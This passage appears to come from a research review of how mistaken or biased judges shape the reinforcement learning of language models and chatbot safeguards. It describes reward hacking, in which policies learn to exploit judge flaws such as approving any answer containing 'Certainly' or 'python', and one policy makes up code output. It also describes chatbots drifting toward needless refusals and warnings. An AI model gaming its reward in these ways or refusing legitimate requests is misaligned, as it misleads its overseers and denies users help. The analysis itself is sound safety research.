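Rad and colleagues turn this gap into an equation for how the share of bad responses changes over time. Leaving out a factor for how the responses divide into different types, it is

$$\frac{db}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{s}\,\left[b(1-b)\right]^2$$

where *η* is the learning rate. One factor of *b*(1 − *b*) is there because the policy learns by comparing good responses with bad ones, which it can't do if it hardly ever produces one of the two. The other reflects how language models turn internal scores into probabilities: the same change in score moves a probability less when it is already close to 0 or 1.

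Everything on the right except *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* alone sets the direction.

- If *J* is above 0, the share of bad responses falls towards zero.
- If *J* is 0, nothing pushes the policy either way, and it drifts by chance.
- If *J* is below 0, the share of bad responses rises towards 100%, and more training makes the policy worse.

The theory treats each request as a separate problem, so *J* must be positive on each one, not just overall. If the judge always misreads the doctor's question about sedatives as harmful, it approves every refusal and rejects every good answer. *J* is then −1, and the chatbot learns to refuse as fast as it would learn to answer from a perfect judge. If the judge instead misreads the question at random 30% of the time, *J* is 0.4 and the chatbot learns to answer.

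The slowdown depends on the stage of training. Rad and colleagues suggest that a *J* of 0.5 means roughly twice as many steps. That is about right when half the responses are bad, but *s* changes as the policy improves. For the judge with approval rates of 90% and 30%, the formula gives the following.

| Share of bad responses | Gap with this judge | Gap with a perfect judge | Relative speed |
|---|---|---|---|
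| 90% | 1.25 | 3.33 | 38% |
| 50% | 1.22 | 2.00 | 61% |
| 10% | 1.64 | 3.33 | 49% |

The slowdown becomes severe when bad responses are rare. With a perfect judge, the remaining share of bad responses eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*², where *t* is the number of training steps so far. With any fixed rate of wrong rejections, it shrinks only in proportion to 1/*t*. Cutting the share to a tenth then takes ten times as many steps in total, instead of about three times as many. This could matter for safeguards, because developers usually want dangerous answers to be very rare. The difference is probably smaller in practice, because with groups of eight responses, most groups would contain no bad response at this stage, and those groups provide no training signal even with a perfect judge.

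### Flipping rewards on purpose

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to write Python programs. They checked each program with unit tests, then flipped some of the results at random, separately for each program. They used about 10,000 training problems, groups of eight and no penalty for drifting from the starting model. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps. The untrained model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt.

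| *J* | Wrong approvals | Wrong rejections | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1.0** | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| **0.7** | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| **0.3** | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| **0.3** | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| **0.0** | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| **−0.1** | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changed where the theory predicted. The size of the collapse at *J* = −0.1 is harder to explain. According to the formula, the push there should have been less than a third as strong as in the run with 70% wrong approvals, which gained only 1.8 points. Rad and colleagues suspect that the worsening model wrote longer responses, which the training software cut off and scored as 0. That would have added wrong rejections and lowered *J* further.

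The experiments don't settle whether noisy training ends up at the same level as clean training. The runs with *J* above zero stopped after two passes through the data, at clearly different levels, though all were still consistent with a common endpoint. Rad and colleagues say they are agnostic about what longer training would have done.

At the same *J* of 0.3, wrong approvals do more harm than wrong rejections. The spread of rewards at the start of training explains this better than the late-training rates Rad and colleagues point to, since wrong rejections cause the slower 1/*t* decline. About 87% of the model's first programs were wrong, so a judge that makes only wrong rejections approves very few of them. This makes *s* small and gives the few approvals a lot of weight. If every problem were equally hard, the gap would be 1.56 with only wrong rejections and 0.68 with only wrong approvals.

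By the same formula, the order reverses once more than half the responses are good. When only 10% are bad, the gap is 0.68 with wrong rejections alone and 1.76 with wrong approvals alone. Wrong rejections might therefore slow training more than wrong approvals do when a chatbot already handles most requests well. This inference applies only to random mistakes, and a wrong approval that the policy can learn to trigger is far more dangerous.

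### Flipping whole groups

Larger models have tolerated a lot of noise. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems with PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO. For some of the questions, they flipped the rewards for all of the model's responses. With 40% of questions flipped, accuracy on MATH-500, a standard test, rose from 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with a peak of 75.85% without flips. With 50% flipped, where *J* is zero, training failed.

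But the result didn't hold for every model. Llama-3.1-8B fell to 0% on the same test when Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 30% of questions. *J* is 0.4 at that noise level, so the theory predicts slower learning, not a collapse. Lv and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama's weaker reasoning and conclude that only models that reason well are robust to noise.

They also tried learned reward models on open-ended requests, which is closer to what a safety judge does. They trained three reward models to different levels of accuracy and compared the resulting chatbots, with GPT-4o choosing the better response. The chatbot trained with the 85% accurate reward model beat the one trained with the 75% accurate model by a net 4% of comparisons, and the one trained with the 65% accurate model by 25%. The mistakes were the reward models' own and probably not random. The least accurate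 model's scores also varied much less, which could itself have weakened training.

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) compared different ways of flipping the same share of rewards. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, each with three unit tests, and scored it by the average share of tests its programs passed on 90 other problems. In the main experiment, they flipped the results for a whole group of responses at once and redrew the flips each time a problem came up.

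Late in training, scores at every flip rate from 5% to 20% were within one point of the 0.890 reached in clean training, and the score at 30% was two points below it. The uncertainty is larger than these differences. At 20%, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Peak scores were 8 points lower than in clean training at 40% flips and 30 points lower at 50%.

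Flipping a whole group has a simple effect on GRPO. Every reward *r* becomes 1 − *r*, which reverses the sign of every advantage and changes nothing else. If this happens with probability *f*, the average advantage is

$$(1-f)A - fA = (1-2f)A$$

so 20% flips leave 60% of the signal, still pointing the right way.

Flipping single responses did more damage than flipping whole groups. At a rate of 10%, Qwen3 8B peaked at 0.864 with single-response flips and 0.891 with whole-group flips, compared with 0.900 for clean training. Lv and colleagues had expected the opposite, and flipped whole questions because they thought single-response flips would slow training without much effect on the final result. Plesner and colleagues had only two runs with single-response flips, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but there is a good reason to expect one.

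Suppose the policy answers a question correctly all eight times. If the judge flips its verdicts on the whole group, all eight rewards are 0 and the policy learns nothing. If it flips only one, that response gets an advantage of −2.65 although it is just as good as the others. Rad and colleagues' formula also shows single flips doing more harm. On a question where 10% of responses are bad, flipping 10% of verdicts individually leaves 62% of the usual gap between good and bad responses, while flipping 10% of whole groups leaves 80%.

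A safety judge could make either kind of mistake. If it misreads the request, it will probably misjudge the whole group, and if it misreads a response, it may misjudge only that one. But a judge that misreads a request once will often misread it again, and Plesner and colleagues say their controlled experiments don't model such persistent blind spots. They also ran training with two model judges, whose mistakes were not random, and the policy trained with the weaker judge peaked at 0.704.

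### When random mistakes lower the final result

Slower learning means a worse result if training stops after a fixed number of steps, as it does in practice. In principle, a developer can make up for this with more computing power.

That isn't always possible when training penalises the policy for moving away from its starting model. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that with a fixed penalty, random mistakes lower the accuracy at which training settles, however long it runs. In their model, and leaving out a small constant that keeps the calculation stable, the final share of good responses *a* satisfies

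$$\frac{a}{1-a} = \frac{a_0}{1-a_0}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{J}{\beta s}\right)$$

where *a*₀ is the starting model's share of good responses, *β* is the strength of the penalty and *s* is again the standard deviation of the rewards, measured at the final policy. Training multiplies the odds of a good response by an amount that grows with *J* and shrinks with *β*. Because the policy stops where the reward's pull balances the penalty's, a weaker pull means that it stops sooner.

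The loss can be large or negligible, depending on *β*. If half of a model's responses are good at the start and *β* is 1, training with the judge that has approval rates of 90% and 30% brings the model to about 81% good responses, while a perfect judge would bring it to practically 100%. If *β* is 0.1, both judges bring it above 99.9%. So the theorem contradicts the claim that random mistakes never affect the endpoint, but with a weak penalty the effect may be too small to notice. El Mansouri and colleagues also prove that the policy ends up better than it started, as long as *J* is above zero.

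Their experiments showed much larger losses from random flips, ranging from 0.2 to 30.7 points depending on the model, according to Gupta and Joshi. The runs combined a penalty with a fixed number of passes through the data and left out clipping, GRPO's usual limit on the size of each update. When El Mansouri and colleagues restored clipping in a short test, the noisy run recovered about 6 points. At least part of the damage therefore came from the training setup and was not an unavoidable effect of noise.

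Rad and colleagues show that the penalty also helps when *J* is negative, because it stops the policy before all its responses become bad. A developer who is unsure of the judge might therefore accept a strong penalty, even though the policy would learn less wherever the judge is right.

The theory also assumes that the policy sometimes produces good responses. If it rarely does, it learns very slowly. Even with a perfect judge, the policy improves more than 100 times more slowly when 1% of its responses are good than when half are. At 1%, the judge that approves 90% of good responses and 30% of bad ones improves the policy at only 13% of the perfect judge's speed.

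Chance also matters more at this stage. With groups of eight, 92% of groups would contain no good response, so any approvals in them would go to bad responses. If the mistakes are random, the resulting pushes cancel out over many groups, but each one still changes the model, and the equation describes only the average push. The theory also treats requests separately, although in a real network an update on one request affects the answers to others. Either effect might help explain why Llama collapsed when *J* was well above zero, though Lv and colleagues didn't test this. A chatbot that almost always refuses a certain kind of medical question would be in a similar position, because even a fairly accurate judge would have few good answers to reward.

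### Gains from random rewards

Experiments on noise are hard to interpret because some models improve even when the reward contains no information about correctness. Gupta and Joshi describe the best-known case, from *Spurious Rewards* (2025) by Rulin Shao and colleagues. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. *J* is zero for random rewards, so the theory predicts no systematic gain. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and the Qwen model's gains largely disappeared on the newer AIME 2025 problems.

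Researchers disagree about the cause. Shao and colleagues argued that clipping favours responses the model already tends to give. For this model, those include reasoning in the style of computer code, which works well on mathematics. On this view, training made that style more common even though the reward did not favour it.

Others suspect that the model had already been trained on the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore repeated the training on newly generated arithmetic problems, which the model couldn't have memorised. Correct rewards led to steady improvement, random and incorrect rewards gave small and unstable gains at best, and inverted rewards made performance collapse. These results are much closer to what the theory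 predicts.

A third group of researchers found gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family too. They calculated that the bias from clipping is too small to explain the gains, and they suggest that the model's strength explains them instead. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

A high score after noisy training doesn't show that the policy learned from the noisy reward. In another run, Lv and colleagues rewarded Qwen-2.5-7B just for using phrases such as "First, I need to", without checking any answers. Accuracy peaked at 70.21%, less than two points below the run with 40% flips, then declined as the model's reasoning grew too long to finish. They take the high peak as evidence that the model had learned to reason before reinforcement learning began. If so, most of the rise from 5% to 72% in the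 run with 40% flips required little information from the judge, and that run is a weak test of how well learning survives noise.

Learning the required format can produce a similar illusion. Plesner and colleagues penalized responses without a code block and never flipped that penalty. Even at a 50% flip rate, when the test results carried no information on average, the score peaked at 0.599, up from 0.487 before training. The model could have made some of this gain by finishing its answers and putting the code in the required block.

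In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), Yuxuan Zhu and Daniel Kang found that a baseline reward for format alone consistently produced better models on mathematics than training on wrong answer keys did. They took the wrong keys from the model's own mistakes and removed some that turned out to be correct, which Gupta and Joshi put at 16.4%. After this cleaning, accuracy averaged over five tests was 1.5 points lower than with clean data when 10% of the keys were wrong, and 9.8 points lower when all of them were. These mistakes aren't random, because a wrong key rewards the same wrong answer every time, and it is one the model already tends to give. With every key wrong, the model's single-attempt score on MATH-500 was about the same as before training. A developer who looked only at that score would have missed the damage, which appeared on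 harder tests and when the model had several attempts at each problem.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from one family of models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. Gupta and Joshi recommend testing more than one family and comparing each result with runs that use random rewards and format-only rewards. The same comparison would make sense for safeguards, since a pretrained chatbot may already be able to refuse and need only a weak training signal to do it more often. If it improves almost as much on shuffled verdicts as on the judge's real ones, its improvement is weak evidence that the judge is any good.

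## The case that repeated training entrenches mistakes

Random mistakes mostly cancel out because each round of training brings new ones. But in many training loops the same mistakes recur, because the model being trained labels the data for its next round or writes the responses from which the judge picks the next round's examples. Without an outside check, such as human labels or an answer key, training may entrench these mistakes.

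### Confirmation bias in pseudo-labelling

Image recognition researchers encountered this problem years before developers began using language models as judges. Because labelling images by hand is slow, they trained a network on a small labelled set, had it label the remaining images, and trained it further on those labels, called pseudo-labels. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) defines confirmation bias as overfitting to a network's own incorrect pseudo-labels.

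A safeguard trained on its own labels could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a classifier puts the chance that the doctor's question about sedatives is harmful at 60%. If a developer rounds this up to the label "harmful" and trains the classifier on it, the estimate might rise to 75%. In the next round the label is the same, and the classifier is more confident in it.

Keeping the label at 60% doesn't solve the problem. The standard training loss moves a prediction in proportion to its difference from the label, so a prediction used as its own label doesn't change. Arazo and colleagues used such soft labels, but they also penalised undecided predictions to keep training from getting stuck, and that penalty pushes a 60% prediction higher. A correction has to come from other examples, either ones with true labels or similar images that the network labelled correctly.

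Arazo and colleagues tried two remedies on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. One was mixup, which blends two images and their labels, so a picture that is 70% cat and 30% lorry is labelled in those proportions. Because the correct label is then rarely 100% one category, the network becomes less confident in its predictions, including the wrong ones. The other remedy was to put more true labels in each batch, the group of examples that the network processes in one step. With only 500 true labels in the training set, a batch of 100 images contained about one true label and 99 pseudo-labels. They repeated the labelled images often enough to get at least 16 into every batch.

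| Training method | Error with 500 true labels | Error with 4,000 true labels |
|---|---|---|
| **Pseudo-labels alone** | 52.4% | 11.4% |
| **At least 16 true labels per batch** | 35.1% | 10.9% |
| **Mixup** | 32.1% | 7.2% |
| **Both** | 13.7% | 6.9% |

Without the remedies, the network grew much more certain of its wrong predictions during training. The damage depended heavily on how good the network was initially. With 4,000 true labels, most of its early pseudo-labels were presumably right, and training on them did far less harm. Requiring at least 64 true labels per batch raised the error with 500 labels in total from 13.7% to 19.4%, so more true labels per batch were not always better.

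The confidence term that helped strong students outperform weak teachers can also entrench mistakes when a student's predictions are worse than its teacher's labels.

### Convergence to the judge's bias

A separate judge can keep a model from reinforcing its own mistakes, because the judge may have information that the model lacks, but it also introduces mistakes of its own. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyzes what happens when a model trains repeatedly on its own output after a judge has filtered it. This process resembles repeated rejection sampling, in which a chatbot trains on the responses it generated that the judge approved.

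They analysed it for linear regression, where the model is just a list of coefficients. The truth is

$$y = x^\top\theta^* + \text{noise}$$

where *x* is a list of features, *y* the outcome and *θ*\* the true coefficients. The model starts with an estimate of *θ*\* from real data. The judge has an estimate too, *θ*c, which Yi and colleagues call its "knowledge center". The judge never reveals this estimate and answers only yes or no. Each round has three steps.

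1. Generate. The model produces artificial data points from its current coefficients.
2. Verify. The judge keeps a point if its *y* is close enough to the value that *θ*c predicts.
3. Retrain. A new model learns only from the points that the judge kept.

The filter moves the model toward the judge's estimate, as an example with one coefficient shows. Suppose the true value is 2, the judge's estimate is 2.3, and the judge keeps any value within 1 of its estimate. A model that is exactly right produces values centred on 2, with a standard deviation of 1. The judge discards more low values than high ones, so the values it keeps average 2.21. The next model therefore starts at 2.21, and the one after that at about 2.27. The movement stops at 2.3, where the judge discards as many low values as high ones.

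The general theorem gives an upper limit for $D_k$, the model's average squared distance from the judge's estimate after *k* rounds:

$$D_k \le \rho^{2k} D_0 + \text{sampling noise}$$

Here *ρ* is a constant between 0 and 1, so the influence of the starting model shrinks by the same factor each round. The sampling noise disappears if the number of approved points per round keeps growing. The true coefficients don't appear in the bound. A stricter judge brings the model to *θ*c faster but doesn't change where it ends up.

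Yi and colleagues describe three outcomes. With an unbiased judge, the model keeps improving and approaches the truth. With a mildly biased judge, it improves at first, because filtering removes much of the random error in its original estimate, then levels off or gets worse. With a strongly biased judge, it ends up worse than it started.

Whether a given bias counts as mild or strong depends on how good the model already is. A made-up recursion, which is much simpler than the one in the theorem, makes this easy to see. Let *e* be a safeguard's error, positive if it is too lax and negative if it is too strict. The judge is somewhat too lax, with a bias of 0.3, and each round moves the safeguard 20% of the way towards the judge:

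$$e_{k+1} = e_k + 0.2\,(0.3 - e_k)$$

| Round | Safeguard that starts very lax | Safeguard that starts slightly lax | Safeguard that starts too strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1.00 | 0.10 | −0.50 |
| **1** | 0.86 | 0.14 | −0.34 |
| **5** | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| **10** | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| **20** | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.29 |

The same judge improves the very lax safeguard and makes the slightly lax one worse. The strict safeguard is nearly perfect after five rounds and then becomes too lax, so a developer who stopped evaluating it at round five would conclude that the loop works and might keep running it. In all three cases the judge's mistake persists but does not compound, since the safeguard's error never ends up beyond 0.3. If an outside check using true labels also moved the safeguard 20% of the way towards zero in each round, it would settle at 0.15.

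The experiments by Yi and colleagues support the theory, though they provide little evidence about language models with biased judges. In a 60-round simulation of linear regression, the model converged to the biased judge's estimate instead of the true value. Yi and colleagues also trained a generator of handwritten digits on 500 real images, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the tenth of its output that a second network, the judge, rated most realistic. They scored the generator on a standard measure of distance from real images, where lower is better. With a judge trained on 60,000 real images, the score fell to 21.17, while a generator trained directly on all 60,000 images scored 17.56. With weaker judges, the images stopped improving early or became worse than before. Even the strong judge rejected too many images of the kinds that were hard for the generator to produce, which reduced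 variety.

Their test with a small language model used news summaries, and the judge scored each one by its overlap with a human-written reference. Performance rose and then levelled off. Because the judge relied on human-written references, the test shows that filtering can help a language model over several rounds, but it doesn't show how a biased judge would affect the model.

Applying the theorem to safeguards also assumes that a single correct set of coefficients exists. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that a single true model may not exist for natural language, and safety rules are open to dispute too. But the basic mechanism does not require this assumption. If a judge approves slightly evasive medical answers more readily than direct ones, a chatbot trained repeatedly on the approved answers will probably drift towards evasion, even if nobody can say exactly how direct the ideal answer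 would be.

### When the model votes on its own answers

Some training methods don't use a separate judge. In majority-vote training, a model answers each question several times, and the most common answer is treated as correct. Responses that match it get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. The method is based on the assumption that a model's right answers tend to agree, while its wrong answers tend to differ from one another.

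He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, distinguish label accuracy, the share of questions on which the majority answer is right, from reward accuracy, the share of responses that get the right reward. The two can differ widely. Gupta and Joshi report figures from *TTRL* (2025), an early paper on majority-vote training by Yuxin Zuo and colleagues. At the start of training, only 37% of the labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were.

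Suppose the correct answer is 12 and eight responses give 15, 15, 15, 12, 9, 7, 20 and 4. The majority answer, 15, becomes the label, so the three responses that gave it are wrongly rewarded and the correct response is wrongly denied a reward. The other four are also wrong, but they rightly get no reward, so half the rewards are right even though the label is wrong. In *TTRL*, if every question counts equally, about 87% of rewards must have been right even on the questions with wrong labels, which means the wrong majority answers were winning with few votes.

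A method with high reward accuracy can still make a policy worse on some questions. When the majority answer is wrong, the method rejects every correct response and approves some wrong ones. This makes *J* negative, so the theory of random mistakes predicts that the policy will get worse on that question. As it gets worse, the rewards also become less accurate. Once the policy answers 15 all eight times, every reward on the question is wrong, although the label is no worse than before. Reward accuracy therefore falls towards label accuracy as a policy's answers become unanimous. Learning on the question also stops once they are unanimous, because GRPO relies on differences between rewards and the rewards are then identical.

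He and colleagues prove that the answers do become unanimous under two assumptions, that the majority answer stays the same and that every update makes some progress. If *p* is the majority answer's share of responses, the most that a round of training can achieve is a new share *p*′ with

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where *β* is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the previous round's policy. With a *β* of 1, an answer that starts with 30% of the responses could reach 54%, 76% and 90% in three rounds. Real updates are smaller, but they move in the same direction. The penalty doesn't stop the process because it is measured from a starting point that moves along with the policy. A penalty measured from the original model could stop it in principle. In practice, He and colleagues found that a weak penalty delayed the collapse of training by only about 40 steps.

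They checked the assumptions on four mathematics problems, training on one at a time with 1,024 responses per step. The majority answer to each problem stayed the same throughout, and its share of the responses rose from between 7% and 15% to more than 98% after 50 steps.

He et al. used majority-vote training on a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with a realistic set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first the model matched or beat the same model trained with a true answer key. Later the majority-vote reward kept rising while reward accuracy and test scores fell. Gupta and Joshi report that in one such run, reward accuracy dropped from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps. He et al. then combined all the settings that had made training more stable, but training still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. They saw the same rise and fall with four other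 rewards based on a model's confidence in its own output.

Taking more votes made the problem worse. Runs with 32 responses per question collapsed within 180 steps and runs with 16 within 220, while runs with eight or fewer did not collapse in one pass through the data. More votes average out only the model's random variation, so the majority more reliably matches the model's usual answer. If that answer is a mistake, the mistake becomes a steadier training target.

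Average scores can conceal entrenched mistakes. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time on half the problems and 20% of the time on the other half, where a wrong answer is more common. If training makes it always give its most common answer, it scores 100% on the first half and 0% on the second, and its average rises from 40% to 50%. Gupta and Joshi describe a study with a similar result. Three models together lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and gained it on 0.7%, while accuracy on a single attempt stayed flat or rose.

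A chatbot could become more consistent in the same way without becoming safer. If it refuses the doctor's question five times out of eight, majority-vote training would teach it always to refuse, and if it answers a dangerous question that often, it would learn always to answer. A developer might still see a better overall safety score if the chatbot usually behaved well to begin with. This is an inference from mathematics, and voting is harder to apply to open-ended responses because someone has to decide which count as the same answer.

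### When self-training does not collapse

The same experiments also show limits to the pessimistic view. Majority-vote training stayed stable for 600 steps with 128 training problems or fewer, but with 512 or more, rewards rose while accuracy fell. He and colleagues suggest that a model can memorise answers to a few problems without changing its general behaviour. They also trained a model on 32 problems chosen so that nearly all the initial majority answers were wrong. The model became confident in wrong answers to those problems, but its scores on two competition tests rose.

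In a smaller experiment that helps explain this, He and colleagues trained a model on each of 25 problems separately, this time rewarding it for confidence in its own responses. On 22 of them, training strengthened whatever answer the model had preferred at the start, right or wrong. But training on a problem that the model kept getting wrong could still correct its answer to a different problem. Greater confidence helps on problems where the model's most confident answer is right.

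This may be why majority-vote training can work when developers apply it directly to a small test set. Gupta and Joshi cite a result in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 12.9% to 40.2%, although the model may have seen some of the problems before.

Whether reward accuracy collapses also depends on the model. A version of Qwen2.5-1.5B fine-tuned on reasoning examples kept its accuracy above 0.8 throughout training, while the base model's fell almost to zero by step 200. Every version in the Llama family collapsed, the base model by step 40. Larger models were no less prone to collapse, and Qwen3-4B collapsed sooner than Qwen3-1.7B.

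A model can also judge its own work by checking its solutions, which works better than counting votes. He and colleagues had models check their own solutions to Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Solutions are hard to find but can be checked with simple arithmetic. Reward accuracy dipped around step 200, when the policy began to exploit the checking, then recovered and stayed above 0.5 while the true success rate kept rising. The base model needed a carefully worded checking prompt for this to work, but a version trained to follow instructions succeeded with either of the two prompts tested.

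A model that grades itself can avoid entrenching its errors if grading is easier than answering and draws on different skills. Only some safety judgements meet these conditions. A model can easily check whether a reply contains an insult, but checking whether a dose is safe for a patient with impaired kidneys takes the same medical knowledge as writing the reply, so a model that lacks this knowledge will probably make the same mistake twice.

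### Wrong labels drawn from the model's own errors

Majority-vote training changes the labels and the model together, so it is hard to tell how much harm the wrong labels do. Zhu and Kang kept the labels fixed in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* and found that training on a model's own wrong answers lowered accuracy by 9.8 points.

Zhu and Kang attribute this to a "confirmation bias loop", in which the model earns reward easily by repeating its old answers and so has little incentive to find better ones. Several of their measurements fit this explanation. During training, the model's responses became shorter and less varied. Given several attempts at each problem, the model trained on wrong keys solved up to 6.1% fewer problems than the untrained model, whereas training on correct keys increased the number solved.

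Zhu and Kang's other results fit less well with the idea that the harm comes mainly from wrong keys agreeing with the model's own errors. If that were so, random wrong keys should do less damage, because the model can hardly ever match them, but they did more. With random whole numbers as the answer key, the model fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below its untrained level, and Zhu and Kang stopped training early because performance was collapsing. One possible reason, which they did not test, is that almost every response got a 0, so the rare approvals went to lucky guesses, and GRPO very strongly reinforces a response that is the only one approved in its group.

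Labeling mistakes made by people also did lasting damage. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a data set for translating questions into database queries and corrected the errors they found in 62% of them. Five models were 5 to 12% less accurate when trained on the uncorrected examples than on the corrected ones. Wrong labels that stay the same throughout training are therefore harmful even when the trained model had no part in making them.

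Damage from the model's own errors is harder to notice than damage from random keys, because the model earns high rewards and its score on an easy test barely changes. If a safety team's judge shares a blind spot with its chatbot, the team could likewise see high rewards and stable test scores while the chatbot never learns the cases that both models get wrong.

### Judges that are retrained during the loop

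A fixed judge limits how far a policy can improve, so some developers retrain the judge as well. The obvious way is to let the judge score several responses, treat the highest-scoring one as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected, and train the judge on these pairs. A common loss for this is

$$-\log\sigma(s^+ - s^-)$$

where *s*⁺ and *s*⁻ are the judge's scores for the preferred and the rejected response, and *σ* is a function that turns their difference into a probability. The loss falls as the gap between the scores widens. If the judge's own scores decided which response was preferred, the gap is positive from the start and training makes it wider, whether or not the judge was right. This is confirmation bias again, now in the judge.

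Training the judge to match the safeguard would not help either. If the judge in the earlier recursion also moved 10% of the way towards the safeguard in each round, a safeguard starting at 0.1 and a judge starting at 0.3 would meet at about 0.23. They would then agree, but nothing in the loop would move them closer to zero.

Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, tried to retrain a judge without using its verdicts as labels. Their system has three models. The Challenger writes tasks and earns reward when the Solver's responses to them score badly, the Solver learns to write responses that score well, and the Judge does the scoring. After each round, the Judge trains on pairs of responses whose order depends on how the system produced them:

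- In role pairs, the Solver's response counts as better than the Challenger's response to the same task, because only the Solver has trained to answer well.
- In subtask pairs, the system splits a task into parts, the Solver answers each part, and the Challenger combines the answers. The combined response counts as better than the Solver's single attempt at the whole task.

These assumptions are not always true. Chu and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8, a model from outside the loop, which response in each pair was better. Its choices matched the labels for 87.9% of the role pairs in the first round, but this fell to about 66% as the tasks became harder for both models. For the subtask pairs, its choices matched only 21.1% of the labels in the first round, probably because the Solver was still too weak to benefit from splitting tasks up. They matched most of the labels from the fourth round,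 and later 70 to 80%. If the two kinds of pair were equally common, only about 55% of the Judge's first-round labels were right.

Even so, the system improved for ten rounds. The average score of Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 44.9 to 54.4 on tests with checkable answers, and from 9.6 to 20.8 on open-ended tasks. A version with a frozen Judge improved about as quickly for three rounds, then levelled off at 52.7 and 16.4. Two earlier methods, one based on majority votes, peaked after two rounds. The checkable tests matter most here, because a Judge that had drifted from the truth could not have raised those scores by itself. But the version with the frozen Judge achieved about four fifths of the gain on those tests, so retraining the Judge made a fairly small difference there and a larger one on open-ended tasks.

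The loop was also less closed than the name *J-Zero* suggests. The Judge started as Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing reward model trained on data that humans and AI had both helped build, so it already had outside information about which responses are good. The experiments don't show what would have happened if the Judge had started with a serious blind spot.

The role pairs might not correct such a blind spot. Their labels don't depend on the Judge's current scores, as Chu and colleagues point out, but the Solver has trained on the Judge's scores for many steps. If the Solver has learned to produce something the Judge wrongly rewards, such as needless warnings, its responses will contain more of it than the Challenger's. The label "Solver's response is better" then trains the Judge to reward needless warnings even more.

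A more basic problem with using the subtask pairs for safeguards is that they are based on the assumption that a more complete response is better. That is reasonable for a business plan or a mathematics problem. But when a user asks for help making a weapon, the more complete response is more dangerous, and a judge trained on such pairs would learn the opposite of what the developer wants.

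## The case that training finds and exploits mistakes

Reinforcement learning can make a judge's mistakes more frequent, because the policy writes the responses that the judge grades. Suppose a judge's only mistake is to approve any response that opens with a certain phrase, and 5% of the policy's bad responses do. The judge approves every good response and 5% of bad ones, so its *J* is 0.95 and the theory of random mistakes predicts almost no slowdown. But the phrase guarantees approval, so training makes it more common. If the policy eventually uses it every time, the same judge approves everything and its *J* falls to 0.

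Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that whether a policy can find and reproduce a mistake matters more than how often the judge makes it. They describe judges that approved empty responses or stock phrases, and policies that came to produce little else. Rad and colleagues' theory covers random mistakes in GRPO, but Gupta and Joshi point out that no comparable theory yet covers exploitable ones, so the case rests mainly on experiments.

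### Mistakes planted in an arithmetic judge

Egashira and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They used the answer key as a perfect judge and planted one kind of mistake in it at a time. Each run lasted 500 steps, and at each step the model wrote four responses to each of 64 new questions. With the perfect judge, the share of correct responses rose from about 20% to about 90%.

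They distinguish four outcomes. Training is ideal if the judge makes practically no mistakes, and delayed if the policy learns more slowly but ends at a similar accuracy. It plateaus if accuracy rises but settles well below the ideal, and collapses if accuracy eventually falls. The table gives each trained model's accuracy on 500 fresh questions.

| Planted mistake | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
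|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 85.6% | 93.5% | Ideal |
| **Approves half of all wrong answers, at random** | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delayed |
| **Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker** | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delayed |
| **Approves answers within 10% of the right one** | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| **Approves anything containing "Certainly"** | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| **Approves anything containing "python"** | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

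The plateaus began once whole groups of responses earned the same reward, which stops learning in GRPO. When the judge accepted approximate answers, the policy soon learned to estimate closely enough to pass on nearly every question, and by about step 50 the judge was approving almost all of its wrong answers. The reward did not favor exact answers over close estimates, so it did not train the policy to be exact.

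Planted mistakes produced the same three kinds of outcome with other random seeds and with a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo3, so these outcomes aren't peculiar to small models. But the task was always the same kind of arithmetic, and real judges make many mistakes at once.

### Conditional advantage

"Certainly" and "python" both guaranteed approval, but the models used them differently. Models rewarded for "Certainly" began with the word and then mostly worked through the sum correctly. Those rewarded for "python" wrote Python-like code and made up the code's output. Training had reinforced the way of answering that came with each word.

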